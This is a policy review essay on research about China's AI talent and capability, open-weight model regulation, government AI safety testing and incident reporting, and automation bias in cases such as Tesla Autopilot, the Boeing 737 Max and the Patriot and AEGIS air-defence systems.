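*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) disputed the common assumption that America loses badly and China gains when a leading Chinese-born scientist leaves the United States for China. It cited a paper in *Science* on the Youth Thousand Talents Plan, through which China recruits young scientists from abroad. Those who accepted an award ranked in the top 15 percent of their peers by publications, while those who refused ranked in the top 10 percent. A separate review found that recipients' output fell by 30 percent after they returned.

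Hannas and colleagues also argued that China benefits from scientists who stay abroad. Their example was Gao Huajian, a specialist in the mechanics of materials who joined Tsinghua University in January 2024 after about 40 years overseas, mostly at American universities. China had already been benefiting from his work for two decades. While working in Germany, he was also "overseas director" of a CAS laboratory, and more than 20 of the researchers he trained returned to China and took prominent posts.

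They recommended better pay and laboratories for foreign scientists in the United States, faster citizenship for the best of them, and an end to prosecutions for marginal infractions. They also wanted clear rules on sharing data, and exchange agreements that give the United States at least equal value.

The argument about quality is weaker than the argument about scientists abroad. A top-15-percent scientist is still a good recruit, and scientists often publish less for a while after moving a laboratory across the world. The *Science* paper also found that returnees later published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad, helped by larger budgets and teams. Gao's is a single case from outside AI.

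Newer evidence also weakens the claim that the best scientists stay away. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford brief on chemistry, physics and the life sciences, finds that higher-quality scientists are increasingly the ones who return, though not in every field. ICAS's *Coming Home* counts at least 85 scientists and engineers who left jobs in the United States for Chinese research institutions between early 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025. The number is small compared with the Chinese-born workforce in American science, but it includes chip designers from Apple, whose skills China particularly needs.

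### Whether talent or computing power limits research

Returning scientists matter more if AI progress depends mainly on people, as the respondents to CSET's survey believed. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Resource Democratization: Is Compute the Binding Constraint on AI Research?*, where "compute" means computing power. In 2022 they contacted people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, or who worked in AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

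Ninety percent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, 52 percent would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy compute. They abandoned or rejected projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

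CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* concluded that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". If that were true of China, chip controls would harm its research less than US officials hope, but the survey can't establish this because its respondents all worked in the United States, where they could buy any chip they could afford. People rarely name something they can easily get as their main problem. The 533 respondents were also less than 2 percent of the roughly 31,000 researchers whom Gelles and colleagues had identified.

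The result also does not apply to the leading laboratories. The respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute limits progress on large general-purpose models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers about a future in which AI speeds up their work. Most said that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and more compute shortens that time. The CSET survey is good evidence about ordinary American AI research in 2022, most of which did not involve building the largest models.

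### What papers, citations and authors measure

The main crux is whether counts of papers, citations and authors show what a country can do. Chinese researchers have strong incentives to publish often, and McFaul and colleagues acknowledged that this has produced many poor papers. They therefore also counted citations and highly cited people. CAS's position changes with the measure:

| Measure | CAS's result |
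|---|---|
| STEM papers, 2010–2022 | First in the world |
| Papers in the top 10 percent of their field and year by citations | First |
| Papers in the top 1 percent | First, after passing the University of California system in 2018 |
| Researchers in the top 1 percent by citations, 2023 | Second to Harvard, with 211 |
| Such researchers per 1,000 research staff | About 4, against at least 28 at Harvard |
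| Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards (computing's highest honour) | None |

McFaul and colleagues gave the staff numbers but did not calculate the rates. CAS reported 56,000 research staff and Harvard 7,579. Harvard ranked above CAS, so it must have had at least 212 top-cited researchers. The staff figures date from 2019, and the institutions may define research staff differently, but these problems could not easily explain a sevenfold difference.

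What counts as one organisation matters just as much. CAS comes first in the CNKI data because the ranking counts its 115 institutes together. They published 178,318 STEM papers, over three times as many as Tongji University in second place, but the average institute published only about 1,550, against roughly 53,000 at Tongji.

The totals are more useful than the rates for judging national strength, because China's rivals have to deal with everything its scientists produce, however many people it takes. The rates matter more to a government deciding whether to copy the Chinese system, and McFaul and colleagues warned that CAS's success does not show that the system is more effective than others.

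Citations are also an imperfect guide to quality. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most current AI. Papers whose authors had more access to AI chips were more likely to be accepted at conferences and were cited more, although reputation and connections may explain part of this. Citation counts may therefore understate the quality of good researchers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

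Author counts by country depend on whether researchers are classified by where they work or where they come from. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that, in studies of top AI papers, researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American AI output as Americans did. Counting by employer credits all of that work to the United States. This is a fair measure of what America can do today, but it doesn't show how much America would lose if those researchers left.

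### Chinese models and what would settle the question

Models are a more direct test of capability than papers, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. China could not have come so close without many capable researchers. The obstacles in Bresnick's articles therefore concern the PLA's ability to use AI rather than a general weakness in Chinese AI.

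The models fit the idea of a distinct Chinese approach less well. They are large language models, like those American companies build, and they came from companies such as DeepSeek and Tencent, not CAS. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documented senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on such models alone to reach human-level AI. In December 2025, CSET's *Peer Watch* listed a report on China's support for "embodied" AI, which works through robots, drones and other machines. The Hoover Institution (2025) found, from Chinese policy documents, that Beijing was overhauling its whole research system to favour disruptive technologies. These sources show that China is pursuing more than language models, but not that its other efforts have succeeded.

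Chinese AI work based on brain research or robotics would begin to look like an advantage if it produced a system that did something large models could not, and outside laboratories confirmed it. To compare ordinary research, specialists could grade random samples of Chinese and American AI papers without knowing where they came from, which would avoid the problems with citations. Judging how well the PLA can use this research requires evidence from after a contract is signed, such as delivery records, exercise results, and signs that units kept using a system after its trial ended. The PLA publishes little of this, so its use of AI may take outsiders much longer to judge than the quality of China's researchers.

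## Open models, safety institutes and the limits of human oversight

Many of the Chinese models that have nearly caught up with American ones have open weights, so their developers cannot recall them after release. In October 2023 President Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the implications of open-weight models and recommend how to regulate them. CSET's blog post *Open Foundation Models* discusses what might happen if the government left current open models unregulated.

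The post lists benefits, risks and unclear effects under five priorities: research and innovation, national security and international competition, visibility and oversight, safety and security, and a balanced distribution of power in industry. The same fact can be a benefit under one priority and a risk under another. For example, adapting an open model to a new task takes far less computing power than training it did. This benefits research, because a university that could never afford to train a large model can still customise one, but it is a risk to national security, because a Chinese laboratory short of chips can do the same, which weakens export controls.

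CSET did not rank the priorities, so it took no side on open models in the post, but its recommendations leaned slightly against restrictions. It asked for research into the unclear effects and for light disclosure rules, and warned policymakers not to give too much weight to risks from capabilities that no model yet had.

### The dispute over restrictions

Some advocates thought those future capabilities were the main reason to act. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called for better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and for preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

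The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank, opposed any restrictions on open models. It compared them to encryption, which also has civilian and military uses, and argued that limits would slow innovation and competition without reducing the risk. The comparison works for models already in circulation, which no government can recall, but less well for new ones. As CSET's post pointed out, a handful of rich companies developed many of the popular open models, so a government could watch those companies before they release anything.

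A third response, hosted by Stanford HAI (2024), came from 21 researchers writing in a personal capacity. They wanted the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models and older technologies such as search engines. Under their method, an assessor identifies the threat, describes existing attacks and defences, looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how well society could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

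The researchers applied this test to published studies in seven areas, including biological weapons, disinformation and scams. They found only the research on child sexual abuse material persuasive. In their own preliminary assessments, open models added considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery but little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use AI too.

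In the other six areas, the studies had skipped steps in the test, so there isn't enough evidence to tell whether there is a danger. The test is a sensible way to judge existing models, but it doesn't resolve the Center for AI Policy's concern, because evidence about a much more capable model may become available only after its release.

In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* asks officials to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of performance. That option could be hard to use, since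 officials would need some such estimate to justify a restriction.

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Defenders therefore have about half a year to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

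CSET had advised policymakers not to assume that open models would always lag far behind, and that advice has proved sound. Its post also listed as a benefit that the open ecosystem was based mainly in the United States and allied countries, which might help Washington use it better than its adversaries could. That advantage is smaller now that the strongest open model is Chinese, and an American ban on releasing weights would not cover that model.

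### What safety institutes can test

CSET does not seem to have published a report devoted to AI safety institutes in 2024. Its researchers' views on government testing appear mainly in two replies to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute.

In its February reply, CSET (2024) argued that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should type hostile prompts and also examine the software around the model and the setting in which people use it. A harmless model may leak sensitive data once a company connects it to internal files. For the most advanced models, CSET wanted the developer's own staff to run tests, outside experts to run tests that the developer had designed, and an independent organisation to design and run its own.

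In *RFI Response*, Batalis and Venkatram (2024) advised the institute in December on models used in chemistry and biology. They distinguished what a model can do from whether it helps a malicious user. A chatbot may pass a biology exam without making anyone better at building a weapon. Researchers measure this help with "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The results are hard to interpret. In one study of planning a biological attack, differences in the participants' expertise probably mattered more than whether they had a language model.

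Specialised design tools are also hard to test for safety. The same physics makes a protein stable whether it is a medicine or a toxin, so a tool that can improve one can improve the other. A tool that fails to design a toxin may simply be a bad tool. Batalis and Venkatram concluded that it was still unclear what safety tests for such models should measure.

An institute also needs access to models that companies want to keep secret, and it may want to keep its test questions secret too. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a solution that the CSET grantee OpenMined tried out with Anthropic and the UK institute. Each side first provided a fake version of its model or data, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real model or data. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment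 that hides its contents even from the cloud company running it, received the real model and data in encrypted form. It ran the test, sent the results only to the authorised researcher, and shut down.

This took 28 minutes, of which the transfers and computing took just over one. People spent the rest writing the test and agreeing on it.

Neither side risked any secrets, because the small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and the institute's dataset consisted of five sample rows. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The exercise is good evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint test in this way, but it provides little evidence on whether the method could protect a frontier model running on many processors. Trask and colleagues list information leaking between processors among the problems they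 still have to solve.

### Voluntary testing and binding rules

Anthropic took part in that exercise voluntarily. The US institute's first guidelines on preventing misuse, published in draft in July 2024, were also voluntary, as the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) notes.

Helen Toner also wanted binding rules. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, told senators that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. She served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, and said this had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She stressed that these were her own views, not CSET's.

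Toner agreed with AI companies that the science of AI safety is immature. The companies often argue that this makes regulation premature, but she thought it was a reason to act, since they keep building more capable systems anyway. Many of her proposals would work without reliable safety tests. She wanted developers of high-stakes systems to disclose their training data, test results and incidents. She also called for whistleblower protections, clearer liability rules and federally licensed independent auditors. The auditing proposal is the weakest, because auditors would need agreed standards to check companies against.

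In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) argued that agencies should start with the powers they already have, because a new AI agency would take years to fund and staff, and teaching aviation experts about AI is easier than teaching AI experts about every industry. They used the Federal Aviation Administration as a test case and found that its powers generally cover AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but that it needs to update its procedures for software testing, pilot licensing and cybersecurity. They also warned that agencies across the government lack AI specialists and good ways of testing AI.

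As Corrigan and colleagues acknowledged, the approach has a large gap because general-purpose chatbots may not fall under any agency. These are the models that most worry Toner. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust system for tracking and licensing these models would almost certainly require new legislation.

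The Supreme Court made the approach harder in June 2024 by ending the Chevron doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. CSET researchers discussed the consequences in Fortune's *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers’ efforts to regulate AI* (2024). An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court. The FAA probably faces less risk than most agencies because Congress gave it explicit power over aircraft safety, so aviation may be an unusually favourable test case.

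Regulators also need to know what goes wrong after release. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, studied reporting systems in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Healthcare had relied on voluntary reports, which left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They proposed that the law require reports of certain AI incidents, with voluntary reports from organisations and reports from the public to cover the rest. An independent agency would investigate serious cases, as safety boards do after plane crashes.

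In 2023, the main AI incident databases depended on the public to submit press reports. The AI Incident Database had 547 incidents by September 2023, but such a count partly reflects what journalists notice. CSET's February 2024 reply to NIST said officials should judge severity partly by how many people an error affects. Otherwise, a small harm to millions would never count as serious.

A reporting law also has to specify what companies must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, experts still had not agreed on a definition of an AI "incident".

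Both governments renamed their institutes that year. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*), and in June the Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dropping "safety" from the names suggests a change of priorities, but the AI Security Institute still describes its grants as supporting both security and safety work. Neither institute gained the power to block a release when it was renamed.

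By December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer. None was yet law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

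Schiff's bill goes well beyond the "light-touch" measures Toner proposed in 2024. It would also depend more on testing, because a regulator that must approve or reject a model needs tests that can justify the decision. Batalis and Venkatram's account suggests that such tests were not ready for biological risks in 2024.

### Automation bias

Testing before release cannot catch every fault, so companies and armies often rely on a person to approve or override what a system does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined why that person may fail. Someone with automation bias can make an error of omission, doing nothing because the system gave no warning, or an error of commission, following the system when it is wrong.

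Kahn and colleagues looked for causes in the user's knowledge and confidence, the design of the system, and the rules and training of the organisation that uses it. They illustrated each with a case.

Kahn and colleagues used Tesla as their case study on users. In 2016 a driver died while watching a film with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more alerts through a software update. Drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later. Kahn and colleagues recommended qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can and cannot do.

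Aviation was the case study for design. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing lets them override its warnings. Both approaches have good safety records, though each has failed. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people after the company added stabilising software and told pilots too little about it. In 2009 the autopilot on an Air France Airbus shut off over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the plane amid many confusing alarms. Some investigators feared that pilots had lost skills because automation rarely left them in control. Kahn and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should keep to a consistent design and explain any departure from it.

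### Patriot and AEGIS

The third case compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them, and they offer similar levels of automation. The crew can identify each target themselves, or they can let the system identify threats and then choose whether to fire. In the most automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it.

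The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide. Critics said Army training relied on rote drills instead of judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust the system.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including problems with Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. In some of the incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person approved the shot after it misidentified the target.

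The Navy gave people more of the work. Several trained sailors help identify each target, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend.

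Kahn and colleagues inferred that organisations can push staff towards or away from trusting a machine, and that either can end in disaster. They recommended that organisations review their rules regularly as the technology changes.

The Patriot half of the comparison is stronger because the Army's guidance came before the accidents and fits what the operators did. The Navy manual came three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect lessons from the shootdown and is weak evidence of how the Navy trained crews beforehand. The two services also faced different threats in different wars, so their accidents cannot show which policy is safer.

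### How much the cases prove

Kahn and colleagues concluded that a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent all accidents. That is certainly true, but a single accident would prove it. Policymakers need to know how often human oversight fails and how often it prevents harm. They can't learn this from three cases chosen because something went wrong. The report does not count the times a Patriot operator stopped a mistaken launch or a pilot corrected an autopilot.

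Several of the accidents are also poor examples of automation bias. The Vincennes crew trusted the machine too little, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The 737 Max pilots had software that Boeing had not properly explained, which is different from trusting it too much. The cases better support the broader point that people can supervise a system only if they understand it and have time to question it. The Patriot operators who approved the wrong targets are the clearest example.
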